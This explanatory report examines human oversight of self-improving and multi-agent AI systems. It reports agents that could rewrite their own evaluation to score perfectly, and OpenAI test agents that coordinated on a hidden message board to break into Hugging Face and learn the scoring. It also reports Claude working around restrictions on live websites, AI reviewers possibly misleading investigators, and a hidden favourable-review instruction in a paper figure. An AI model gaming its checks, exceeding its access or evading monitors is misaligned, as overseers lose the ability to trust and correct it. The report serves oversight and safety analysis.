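Zhang and colleagues suggest letting the system change its own evaluation in future work. They kept the evaluation fixed in all their experiments, so they did not measure what would happen. The danger is that a paper-review agent could change the marking so that every answer counts as correct. It would then score 1.0, become a favoured parent and pass the new marking on to its children. People looking at the rising scores could not tell whether the agents had improved or the marking had become easier.

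A survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), distinguishes systems that improve against a fixed, external evaluator from systems that can also change the criteria, which leaves them with no fixed external standard. To regain control of the second kind, people would need another evaluation that the agents cannot edit and that overrules the first.

Some researchers let the model judge its own work because they see no good alternative. Tang (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision*, argues that even experts cannot always reliably assess a model's output on open-ended research. In Tang's system, a single model proposes ways to organise a team of agents, runs them, evaluates the results and then trains on the records of that work. After two rounds, it performed 1.2 to 1.6 times better per unit of output on four public benchmarks. Those benchmarks are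 still an outside check, but they may not cover the research that people cannot assess.

A fixed evaluator isn't enough to guarantee safety either. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that no automatic check can be perfect if the proposed changes can depend on its decision. For example, a change could predict the check's decision and be written to make the agent worse if accepted but better if rejected, so either decision would be wrong. The proof covers a fully general setting, and developers can avoid accepting harmful changes by using a strict check that sometimes rejects good ones. But the proof gives developers a reason to hide the evaluator's code from the agents as well as protect it from editing.

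A protected check can give a firm guarantee in a narrower setting. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) describes a program that learns a rule by asking a teacher yes-or-no questions and may rewrite the part that chooses the questions. No matter how the program rewrites that part, the check blocks any question whose answer already follows from earlier answers, and it recognises when the program has learned the whole rule. However, the check needs a correct description of the possible rules, and Lu proves that no general procedure can extract one from arbitrary code. People can therefore let the method of proposing changes vary, but someone still has to supply the knowledge that makes the check valid.

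### The case for opening the system

Jenny Zhang, first author of *Hyperagents*, gives a practical reason for letting agents edit the procedure. She says in VentureBeat's *Meta researchers introduce hyperagents to unlock self-improving AI for non-coding tasks* that handcrafted meta agents "can only improve as fast as humans can design and maintain them", since a person has to update the rules whenever something changes or breaks. The experiments with two tasks do not measure this upkeep, which could be substantial for a company with hundreds of changing tasks.

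For safety, the researchers again used a sandbox, resource limits and full logs, and kept the final test tasks away from the agents. But they warn that self-modifying systems could evolve much faster than people can audit them, and that these safeguards may become strained or infeasible as the systems grow more capable. They see the central challenge as balancing the benefits against how far people are willing to trust a system without constantly verifying it.

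Zhang and colleagues say that the fixed evaluator and parent selection make the experiments safer, but they regard both as limits to remove eventually. They imagine systems that modify their evaluation, their execution environment and one day their hardware, once people have worked out sufficient safety measures. They recommend varied and regularly refreshed tests, tasks held back from the agents, and human oversight to counter agents that game the evaluation. These remedies work only if people control at least part of the evaluation, which is a good reason to let systems modify that part last, if at all.

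Zhang expects engineers to stop writing the improvement logic themselves and become auditors who stress-test the system and decide which goals are worth pursuing, just as people don't recompute every step a calculator performs. The comparison is weak because a calculator's procedure stays the same after people have tested it. Zhang also recommends letting agents experiment freely in a sandbox and carefully validating any change before it affects real systems, which is stronger advice.

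### Reviewing a method that keeps changing

The Darwin Gödel Machine proposes changes through a fixed procedure that a reviewer can learn once and keep in mind when reading each change, whereas a hyperagent's procedure may differ in every lineage. A change to the meta agent can also affect later generations without changing the current agent's score, so testing the current agent is not enough.

People also learn less from reading a single lineage than they did in the older archive, where doing so saved a lot of time. The best grader in one mathematics run seemed to need only five code changes, but Zhang and colleagues report that these drew on insights and tools from earlier generations. Meta agents can read the whole archive, so some influences on an agent may come from outside its line of descent.

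The agents started keeping performance records and writing notes in plain English, which could help a reviewer. In one note, an agent called an earlier version "too harsh" and planned to combine it with a more balanced one. But the agents write these notes themselves, and later agents act on them, so an unreliable note could mislead the system as well as the reviewer.

Keeping the language model fixed also does not guarantee that the system will stay within known limits. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) compares such a system to a craftsman whose hands stay the same while the workshop improves. Progress levels off if the range of changes an agent can make stays fixed, but better tools may widen that range. Hyperagents levelled off within a few hundred iterations, perhaps because the tasks and the evaluation were fixed.

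Automatic screening can take over part of the work. Xataka's *Los agentes de IA están aprendiendo a mejorar su propio software* describes a later system, built on Hyperagents, that predicts whether a change will make the agent worse and lets the agent revise the change before testing. On 166 unseen programming tasks, the success rate was almost 30% with the predictor and about 22% without it. The predictor is designed to detect lower performance, so it may not flag a change that raises the score by cheating. The system can also improve the predictor, so reviewers have another changing part to understand.

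Separating the procedure from the work it improves answers the objection better. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (Zhou, 2026) argues that a system with a single layer cannot separate the optimiser from what it optimises. Zhou's system has one layer that performs tasks, a second that rewrites the first, and a third that rewrites the second layer's strategy. The third layer's own code is frozen, and the scores and the division of the data are out of the agents' reach. The system still improved by 15 to 39 percentage points on four text-based games, but it made no progress on a game that was too hard for its language model.

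If the layers were separate, people could approve changes to the procedure and leave the rest to automatic tests. Suppose that one change in ten affects the procedure and that any change takes five minutes to read. In a run of 10,000 agents, people would spend about 83 hours reading, instead of the 833 needed to read every change. The work would still grow with the population unless people froze the procedure after reviewing it, giving up any improvements later rewrites might bring.

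## OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts: more output than people can read

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error and announced revisions to 14 others. OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. The process was not evolutionary, because no manuscript is a mutated copy of a higher-scoring one. This report includes the release as a test of review capacity, because mathematicians received more work in one day than they could examine in months.

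The results took little compute to produce. Most came from one fixed procedure, and the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which covers a smaller release earlier in the year, puts the cost of finding all ten solutions at roughly $2,000, or $200 each.

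Reading the manuscripts was much slower than producing them. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant and only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). The list of abstracts alone runs to about 40 pages.

The sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. Some manuscripts build on results in others, so anyone who finds an error has to trace those dependencies. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts with finding the sign error, while Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI found the problems in an internal audit.

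Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the manuscripts that no proof checker has verified, which are more than half of the total.

### What a proof checker verifies

A proof checker such as Lean verifies that every step of a proof follows from earlier ones, which is the most tedious part of a referee's work. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, explains the process using a small theorem, that if *a* ≤ *b* and *b* ≤ *c*, then *a* ≤ *c* + 1. The proof's author types commands that first derive *a* ≤ *c* and then *a* ≤ *c* + 1. Lean expands these commands into a complete derivation, and a small program called the kernel checks it.

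The kernel treats a statement as a description of a program, and a proof as a program that fits the description. For example, a proof that A implies B is a program that takes any proof of A and returns a proof of B. The kernel only has to confirm that the program returns what the description requires. It doesn't receive the original commands, so the check is the same whether a person, a model or many agents wrote them.

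Formal proofs help greatly when many agents work in parallel. Roughly 10,000 agents found OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof in September, and the formal proof lets people know that the theorem is true without reading any of the agents' work.

In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, with the help of the company's model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean code, and Alpöge did not release a conventional written version. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the non-profit organisation that develops Lean ran the code through the checker and the next day announced its "full confidence" in the proof.

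People do have to trust the checker. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), the security company Trail of Bits shows that a bug let Lean accept a bogus proof of the theorem. The bug affected all stable versions up to 4.33.1, and the developers have since fixed it. Programmers have also written versions of Lean's kernel, the part that checks proofs, in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others.

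An author can also weaken the check within the proof file. Lean has a placeholder, "sorry", that stands in for a missing proof, and Lean then accepts everything built on it. Another shortcut leaves part of the verification to the compiler, which is larger and less trusted software. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* found neither shortcut in the main files of OpenAI's earlier ten results. A program can search for both, so checking for them takes almost no human time per proof.

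### The statement still needs a reader

The kernel confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but a person has to confirm that this statement is the theorem in the title. Suppose a paper claims that every network of a certain kind has a short route between any two points. If the formal definition of that kind accidentally includes two contradictory conditions, no network meets it, so the theorem is trivially true and Lean will accept the proof.

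A dispute of this sort followed OpenAI's announcement in late October that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics. OpenAI kept the 1,147-page proof private and let a committee of five physicists decide how to release it. After the committee published the Lean code, the mathematical physicist Peter Woit objected in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the code establishes only a weak form of existence. The official statement of the prize problem excludes that form unless the proof also establishes further properties. Rerunning Lean can't resolve this objection, because Woit accepts the code but disputes the description of what it proves.

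In *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, Li (2026) calls such a shift from a supported claim to a stronger one "claim drift". Li argues that for a proof-writing agent, a successful check supports only the claim that the result meets the stated formal constraints.

The written proof may also differ from the formal one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave a chatbot a true theorem with a wrong proof and asked it to put that proof into Lean. The theorem was that

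$$p(x) = x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 \ge 0 \quad \text{for } x \ge -1.$$

The written proof wrongly factorised *p*(*x*) as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² and included the claim that neither factor is negative in that range. At *x* = 0 this product is −1, while *p*(0) is 1. The correct factorisation is (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). The chatbot used the correct one and Lean accepted the result, but this did not show that the written proof was correct.

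Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in the Navier–Stokes work. One estimate in OpenAI's paper bounds a function using four more derivatives of the input than of the output, while the Lean version needs five. For another, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different argument. The formal theorem still holds, but its verification doesn't cover the proof in the paper. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

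Software can't remove this work entirely. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee a faithful translation of every mathematical text, because resolving the ambiguities of ordinary language is harder than predicting whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. A model may still be useful for a particular text. GPT-6 Astra found the mismatch over derivatives in under three and a half minutes, although the researchers had told it which lemma they suspected.

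Another approach is to write proofs that are easier to compare. *Unit* (2026) proposes matching each lemma or step in a detailed written proof with a named part of the formal proof. A person could then compare the two proofs part by part, though matching names would not prove that the contents agree.

A checker also does not determine who deserves credit. In August, experts accused OpenAI of failing to acknowledge earlier work in its ten results, as Scientific American reported in *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026). Only someone who knows the literature can raise such an objection.

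### How long the reading would take

About 45% of the manuscripts came with checkable proof code, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). That leaves about 397 without it. Suppose an expert needs a 40-hour week to check one of those manuscripts properly, and an hour to compare a formal statement with its paper. Both figures are guesses. Checking a short argument may take an afternoon, and comparing a statement that uses an unfamiliar definition may take much longer than an hour.

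For the number of readers, a test called First Proof gives a realistic scale. Its organisers had 30 mathematicians vet AI answers to research problems, according to Nature. If 30 people worked full time on nothing else, the reading would take this long:

| Manuscripts | Share with checkable code | Total reading (hours) | Time for 30 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 722 | 45% | 16,200 | 13.5 weeks |
| 722 | 100% | 722 | 3 days |
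| 72,200 | 45% | 1,620,000 | 26 years |
| 72,200 | 100% | 72,200 | 60 weeks |

Formalising everything reduces the work by a factor of about 22, but the work still grows with the number of theorems because someone has to read each one's statement. This is the main difference from AlphaEvolve, where people write one scoring rule for a whole run.

Reading a solution also costs far more than finding one. At $50 an hour, a week of expert time costs $2,000, ten times the average cost of finding one of the earlier ten solutions. A company that pays for the search and leaves the reading to volunteers has little financial reason to slow down.

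Reading the Lean code instead of the papers would not save time, because OpenAI's library has 26 million lines, which would take 26,000 hours at 1,000 lines an hour. Aryal also found that the ideas are hard to follow in the code. Mathematicians usually state intermediate claims to shorten a proof or make it easier to follow. In a random sample of 96 of the library's 524 projects, 40% of the proofs were longer with their intermediate claims than without, compared with 13% in Lean's main human-written library. But that human-written library is unusually polished, and Aryal found that research code by human authors contains about as many steps per theorem as OpenAI's.

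Most people will not need all 722 results. A mathematician who wants to use one theorem can read its manuscript and the ones it depends on, much as a company can read the lineage of a single agent. This works for that mathematician, but it leaves errors in an unpopular manuscript undetected until somebody builds on it.

OpenAI could also have held back the unverified manuscripts. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thinks it should have announced the Lean-verified ones first. Each manuscript would then have been released only after its formal proof passed the checker. The company instead published everything together and continues to add formalisations and corrections, while keeping the earlier versions public.

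### Research without a checker

Most research has no equivalent of the kernel. An experiment can have correct code and accurate measurements and still not support the conclusion in its write-up. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Their write-ups overstated these results, so a reviewer who read only the write-ups would have overrated both methods.

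Mathematicians can discard the prose and keep the formal proof, but a reviewer of an experiment has to go back to the data and perhaps rerun the experiment. Each experimental result therefore still takes a lot of human effort and computing time to check.

An answer key helps where one exists, but people make mistakes in those too. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics, each of which would typically take a world expert about a day or less. The model got 49 right, including several that were marked wrong until the researchers found errors in the human solutions.

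As with AlphaEvolve's surprising result about polynomials, trusting the answer key alone would have meant rejecting correct work. Still, with a key, people only need to read the answers that disagree with it, which are few when the model is good. Open problems have no key, so people have to read every answer.

### AI reviewers

When people can't read all the output, another model can read it first and pass them the doubtful cases, as Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) propose in *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems*.

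How much reading a screening model saves depends on how many faults it misses and how much sound work it flags. In the trial with planted faults in the Darwin Gödel Machine's records, an inexpensive model located about three quarters of the faults and wrongly flagged about one in 16 harmless changes. Nobody has shown that these rates hold for mathematics, but they allow a rough estimate. Suppose that 40 of the 397 unformalised manuscripts contain a serious error. The model would flag 30 of those and about 22 sound ones, so people would read 52 manuscripts instead of 397, which would take about 2,100 hours instead of 15,900.

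The ten remaining faulty manuscripts would pass without any person reading them. With a hundred times the output, people would have to read 5,200 manuscripts, and 1,000 faulty ones would get through. Layered review cuts the number people must read to about an eighth, but that number and the number of missed errors still grow in proportion to output. A second AI reviewer of equal skill would reduce the missed errors by another three quarters only if its mistakes were independent of the first one's, and two models with similar training may well overlook the same gap.

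The reviewer may also be weaker than the author. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, measured how well weaker models oversee stronger ones in four games, and used the results to estimate the success of a chain in which each model oversees the next. They expressed strength in Elo points, the rating system used in chess. A gap of 400 points means that the stronger player should win about ten games out of 11. At that gap, the estimated rates of successful oversight were:

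| Game | Successful oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of hidden identities | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor in code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

These figures are based on models from 2025 and on games in which the stronger side tries to win. Accidental sign errors aren't deliberately hidden, so reviewing mathematics may be easier than the figures suggest. But the size of the gap matters in practice, because OpenAI could review the manuscripts with the same unreleased model that wrote them, while outsiders had to use weaker models.

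An author can also deceive an AI reviewer on purpose. Retraction Watch reports that a publisher withdrew a biomechanics paper because a figure contained a hidden instruction to review the paper favourably, written in tiny text that matched the colour of the graph. This trick wouldn't work on Lean's kernel, because the kernel doesn't interpret prose. If an AI reviewer scored an evolving population, such an instruction could also arise by chance and spread.

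This suggests that AI is more useful in reviewing mathematics when it translates written proofs into Lean than when it judges them. People have to decide whether to believe a model's judgment, but the Lean kernel can check a translation. The kernel will usually reject a faulty translation of an argument, so people can concentrate on checking the statement.

### Speed, novelty and safety

Sheth and colleagues argue that no open-ended system can have speed, novelty and safety at once, so developers have to limit one of them. They define speed as the rate of new artifacts, novelty as how original each artifact is, and safety as output that respects set constraints and avoids harm. They do not measure this trade-off.

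When safety depends on people reading everything, the argument comes down to arithmetic. If *H* is the number of hours that reviewers have each week and *h* the hours they need for each result, they can keep up with at most

$$g = \frac{H}{h}$$

results a week. Unfamiliar work takes longer to read, so more novelty means a larger *h* and a smaller *g*. Thirty full-time reviewers have 1,200 hours a week, enough for 30 manuscripts at 40 hours each. If OpenAI released another 722 manuscripts every week, with 397 of them unformalised, the backlog would grow by at least 367 a week and pass 19,000 within a year.

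Formal mathematics is a partial counterexample. The Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs were produced quickly, are highly original, and satisfy the constraint that a theorem must follow from the axioms. Computers check this, so *h* includes only the time a reviewer needs to read the theorem's statement. At one hour per statement, the same 30 reviewers could handle 1,200 results a week.

The exception covers little beyond whether a result is true. If a model found a correct proof that a widely used encryption method is easy to break, Lean would accept it like any other theorem, and someone would still have to decide whether to publish it. The trilemma therefore seems right about harms that only people can recognise, but too pessimistic about properties that a program can verify.

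How much this matters depends on how much harm a mistake does. Sheth and colleagues accept less safety in art and games, where errors are relatively harmless, and recommend slower exploration in drug discovery. OpenAI's release was closer to art and games, since a false proof misleads people and wastes their time, but its publisher can withdraw it.

### Checked but not understood

In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected to AI companies using famous problems as a benchmark. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Terence Tao and colleagues accept that AI can now solve major problems, but argue that solving them is only a proxy for understanding, which is what mathematicians want. Tao repeated the point in a lecture a month later, warning that "further blind optimization of problem-solving alone" now does harm, according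 to The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*.

In population-based terms, the medallists are objecting to the selection criterion. A count of solved problems rewards a proof that nobody can follow as much as one that opens up a new field. Lean makes the count more reliable, but the count still doesn't measure whether people can follow a proof or whether it opens up a new field. This mattered less when people wrote the proofs, because a mathematician who had solved a hard problem usually understood the solution and could teach it to others.

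Some of the first reactions to the 722 manuscripts support the objection. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, reported that a colleague could not understand the manuscript about one of that colleague's favourite problems. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the manuscripts junk that would have gone straight in the bin if they had come from a stranger. Other mathematicians were enthusiastic, and Michael Douglas of Harvard called the release the start of a new era.

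Models may be able to explain what they have proved. Within hours of the Yang–Mills code's release, other groups were using AI agents to write the kind of explanatory document that the committee had kept private. But an explanation can differ from the proof it describes, as the Navier–Stokes paper did, and a reader must already understand a good deal to notice the difference.

Understanding matters for control because people need it to choose what the system should do next. With only a checker, they can accept or reject an answer, but they can't easily tell whether the question was worth asking or which of 372 results deserves more computing power. OpenAI has promised to pay for workshops and conferences on the major results. These should help, but each event takes mathematicians days or weeks, while the model takes about three hours to produce another result.

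## The July 2026 OpenAI agent incident: stopping a whole collective

Agents with a network connection keep acting while people work out what they are doing. OpenAI faced this problem in July 2026, during an internal test of how well its models find and exploit software flaws. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 communicated through an improvised message board. About 700 of these took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test. These counts come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated at OpenAI's offices with a researcher from Redwood Research.

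### Ten weeks of warnings

The first message on such a board dates from 12 May, during training. OpenAI later published a technical report with the times of the main events:

| Date | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet | The leaders who handled the July outage did not learn of the board |
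| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged network activity, and responders traced it to the test and the board | On-call staff advised that the run could continue |
| 5 July | An internal service had failed, and responders found that agents had gained control of it | OpenAI took the service offline, revoked credentials and began a rebuild |
| 7 July | – | OpenAI resumed the tests |
| 13 July | Hugging Face found the intrusion | Hugging Face cut the agents off |
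| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity at 12:03 UTC | OpenAI began stopping the runs at 17:37 |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion | OpenAI blocked the test from starting again |
| 23 July | – | OpenAI had shut down the main model's family and locked its weights |
| 25 July | – | OpenAI stopped all training of that model and its derivatives |
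| 29 July | OpenAI found another version still running | OpenAI shut it down |

On 19 July, OpenAI made the first stop about five and a half hours after the alarm. In that time, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. But 11 days had already passed since agents set up the July message board, and 68 days since the first message in May.

OpenAI's own timeline shows that its staff saw signs on three occasions before the break-in. This is more troubling than National Law Review's account, which says OpenAI did not detect the activity until one of the targets began tracking the attack. The alarms worked, but nobody put the signs together. OpenAI concedes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some of the signs should have triggered an earlier response.

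The stop on 5 July also shows the risk of restarting too soon. Rebuilding the service happened to wipe the agents' message board, though the responders did not know how much the board mattered. The tests resumed two days later, and by the next day the agents had a new board.

### Four kinds of stop

OpenAI eventually ended the running agents, cut their access, withdrew the model and paused training. Each of these leaves something behind.

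Ending an agent's run stops its actions at once but leaves everything it has written. If new agents can read those notes, a collective can continue after all its earlier members have been stopped. On 12 July a large share of the agents' runs ended together, for reasons METR could not establish. These included the runs of all the main coordinators of the attack that METR had identified. Activity fell sharply, but the message board remained, and other agents continued the attack into the next day. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to OpenAI's systems.

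Cutting access and credentials limits what agents can reach, even if nobody knows which are misbehaving, but it doesn't change what the model has learned. According to OpenAI, the agents that rebuilt the board on 8 July came from a model that had been in training while the earlier board existed. Training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around limits, and serious unauthorised communication rose sharply during one of the training runs behind this model. So although no agent was a modified copy of another, the collective had a form of inheritance, because messages passed discoveries between agents and training passed habits on to later versions of the model.

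A company can cut access only to systems it controls. Hugging Face had to remove the agents from its own machines, and the agents had stored files in an outside account.

Withdrawing a model's weights prevents anyone from starting new agents on it, provided the company finds every copy. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model that drove most of the attack and restricted researchers' access to it. This measure does not stop agents that run on other models. METR's main search for agents that used the board returned 1,074 transcripts from the research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers also use. OpenAI left Sol in service and notes that the agents in the test ran without the safeguards in its products. The tendency to attack infrastructure during the test could fall more than a hundredfold with the ChatGPT instructions and software around the model.

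Withdrawal also makes a model harder to study. METR could read the research model's transcripts but could not run the model to see how it would behave in other conditions. Instead of withdrawing a model, a company could go back to an earlier version, but it would first have to find when the habit appeared in training.

Blocking the next round of training keeps the behaviour from growing stronger or spreading to successor models. OpenAI stopped work on the research model and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Reinforcement learning rewards a model for successful actions, and this stage of training had strengthened the behaviour. The largest planned run was still on hold in late August.

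A training pause leaves existing models in place. It also leaves the tasks and rewards that produced the behaviour, unless people use the time to change them. OpenAI says it used the pause to strengthen its security and extend its monitoring, and stresses that the pause did not halt all research. By October, researchers were testing OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, on physics problems. A fixed waiting period between model generations would make such pauses routine, rather than dependent on an incident.

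### Why stopping is easier than knowing when to stop

Giving the order to stop takes the same effort at any scale, but somebody has to build the software that carries it out. After the incident, OpenAI was still developing company-wide tools to halt tests by task, type of agent or type of work. The company also needs a complete list of where the model is running. OpenAI did not have one, which is why it found another version six days after reporting the whole family shut down.

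The longer agents have been active, the more there is to clean up, so late detection adds to the work of stopping them. In the first hours of 20 July, responders disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created.

Detection takes the most human time. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in a little over five days, an average of about 550 an hour. At ten seconds each, one person can read 360 an hour, so even someone who never slept would have fallen behind. Reading them all would take one person about 194 hours, or nearly five weeks of full-time work.

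Ten seconds is also optimistic, because METR found the messages difficult to interpret without a lot of context. The agents' reasoning is far longer. METR had about 1,300 transcripts, many with millions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. If each transcript had only one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, reading one at 250 words a minute would take 50 hours. Reading them all would take 65,000 hours, or more than 30 years of full-time work.

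METR's three investigators had six days on site, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents and used about $400,000 worth of computing. These AI reviewers made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time. One missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The reviewers also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that some of them deliberately misled the investigators.

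Hugging Face had a better experience with AI analysis. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that a model that sorts security alerts helped the company first notice the intrusion. Its analysis agents then went through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, which would usually have taken people days. Its task was narrower than METR's, because it mainly had to establish what the attackers had touched. However, the commercial models it tried first refused to process the attack records because their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so Hugging Face had to switch to an open model on its own machines.

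Anthropic also took much longer to detect a problem than to stop it, in incidents that involved no large collective. Its models had reached the live internet during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to be offline, the earliest in April. Anthropic took about three months to notice. It began reviewing transcripts on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* gives an idea of how rare such cases are among ordinary runs. At ten seconds per transcript, people would have needed over 1.3 million hours for that search.

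### Stopping unless someone can explain the alarm

OpenAI now automatically monitors all training and testing in which models at least as capable as Sol use tools. Review is layered, from simple detectors to more expensive ones. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. Ten times as many agents therefore need about ten times as much monitoring, which a company can buy along with the agents.

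The most serious alerts go to people, whom OpenAI expects to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under this new rule, somebody would have had to show that it was safe to continue the 27 June run, which went on because nobody saw a need to stop it.

The rule still takes human time. Suppose the monitors wrongly raise their most serious alert for one run in 1,000, and each false alarm takes half an hour to clear. At 10,000 runs a day, people would spend five hours a day on false alarms. At a million runs, they would spend 500 hours a day, which is full-time work for more than 60 people. If they fell behind, the rule would require them to pause the work, so they would keep control but the work would slow down. OpenAI eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe cases, which would remove the delay but also the human judgment about whether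 an alarm is real.

OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the company improved the monitors' ability to spot this kind of behaviour by studying this incident, so a different kind of incident would be a harder test. But in CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm"*, Matt Chessen of the research organisation RAND argues that such swarms' capabilities already exceed people's ability to monitor and supervise them.

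The agents themselves could also have raised the alarm. Some refused to join the attack, and a few tried to stop others from transferring private data, but none alerted a researcher. If developers gave agents an easy way to report problems, a large collective would be harder to keep secret. Suppose each of 1,200 agents had a chance of only one in 400 of reporting what it saw. The chance of at least one report would be

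$$1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{400}\right)^{1200} \approx 95\%.$$

This assumes that the agents decide independently. Agents that run on the same model and read the same messages may all stay silent. When the attack began, over 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board quickly joined it.

### Anthropic cuts the connection

In October 2026 Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations after Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including some US government sites. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* reports that in most cases Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Detection was slow here too. In July, one model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site on unsolved murders, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable" (Fortune, *After Anthropic's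 Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026).

The suspension cut access but left the agents running, the weights in use and training under way. It took one decision, however many agents the company was testing, and nobody had to identify the faulty ones first, so it is a good control when detection is slow. Anthropic also has a narrower control, described in its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. A classifier monitors for attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action before it happens, ends that one task and alerts a person.

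The suspension applied only to evaluations, although some of the unintended actions had happened during ordinary internal use. Claude also still tends to work around restrictions, so the suspension works only if the tests are actually isolated from the internet. In July, OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face even though they had no direct internet access. Tests without the live internet may also fail to reveal how a model behaves when it has access.

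### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act makes the ability to stop a system a legal requirement for some kinds of AI. Under Article 14, developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output
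- interpret that output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- intervene, or interrupt the system with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

A separate article requires organisations that use such a system to give the job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. National Law Review similarly recommends that US companies name a senior person who has the authority to pause a system and understands it well enough to know when.

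Article 14 covers two groups of high-risk systems. One is AI for listed purposes, such as hiring, education, credit scoring, critical infrastructure, law enforcement and border control. The other is AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts, typically where it performs a safety function. The article was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and 2 August 2028 for products.

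Even without the delay, Article 14 would probably not have covered the July incident. An internal cybersecurity test is not one of the high-risk purposes the Act lists, and the Act exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market. That exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, so lawyers could argue that it did not apply to agents that left their test environment, but they would still have to show that the system was high-risk.

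It is fairly clear what "the system" is when a program ranks job applications. It is less clear if an employer instead uses 1,200 agents that leave notes for one another. A button that stopped one agent would leave 1,199 running. Stopping all of them would leave their notes, which new agents could use to continue the work. Disabling the model would also stop unrelated work, and agents on other models could still read the notes.

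The Act does not say which of these counts as the system, but its phrase "safe state" suggests a sensible answer. A population is in a safe state only if its activity cannot resume without a new human decision, so the button would have to reach all the running agents, the software that launches new ones and any shared memory they can read. It would not need to delete anything. An evolving population's archive can do no harm while nothing runs its variants, and investigators will need it, as METR needed the messages.

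Article 14 also requires that people can monitor a system for anomalies as well as stop it, but it doesn't specify how much output one person can monitor. A company could install a good stop button and assign one trained person to watch 1,200 agents, and that person would be unlikely to press it in time.

### Stopping everything or one lineage

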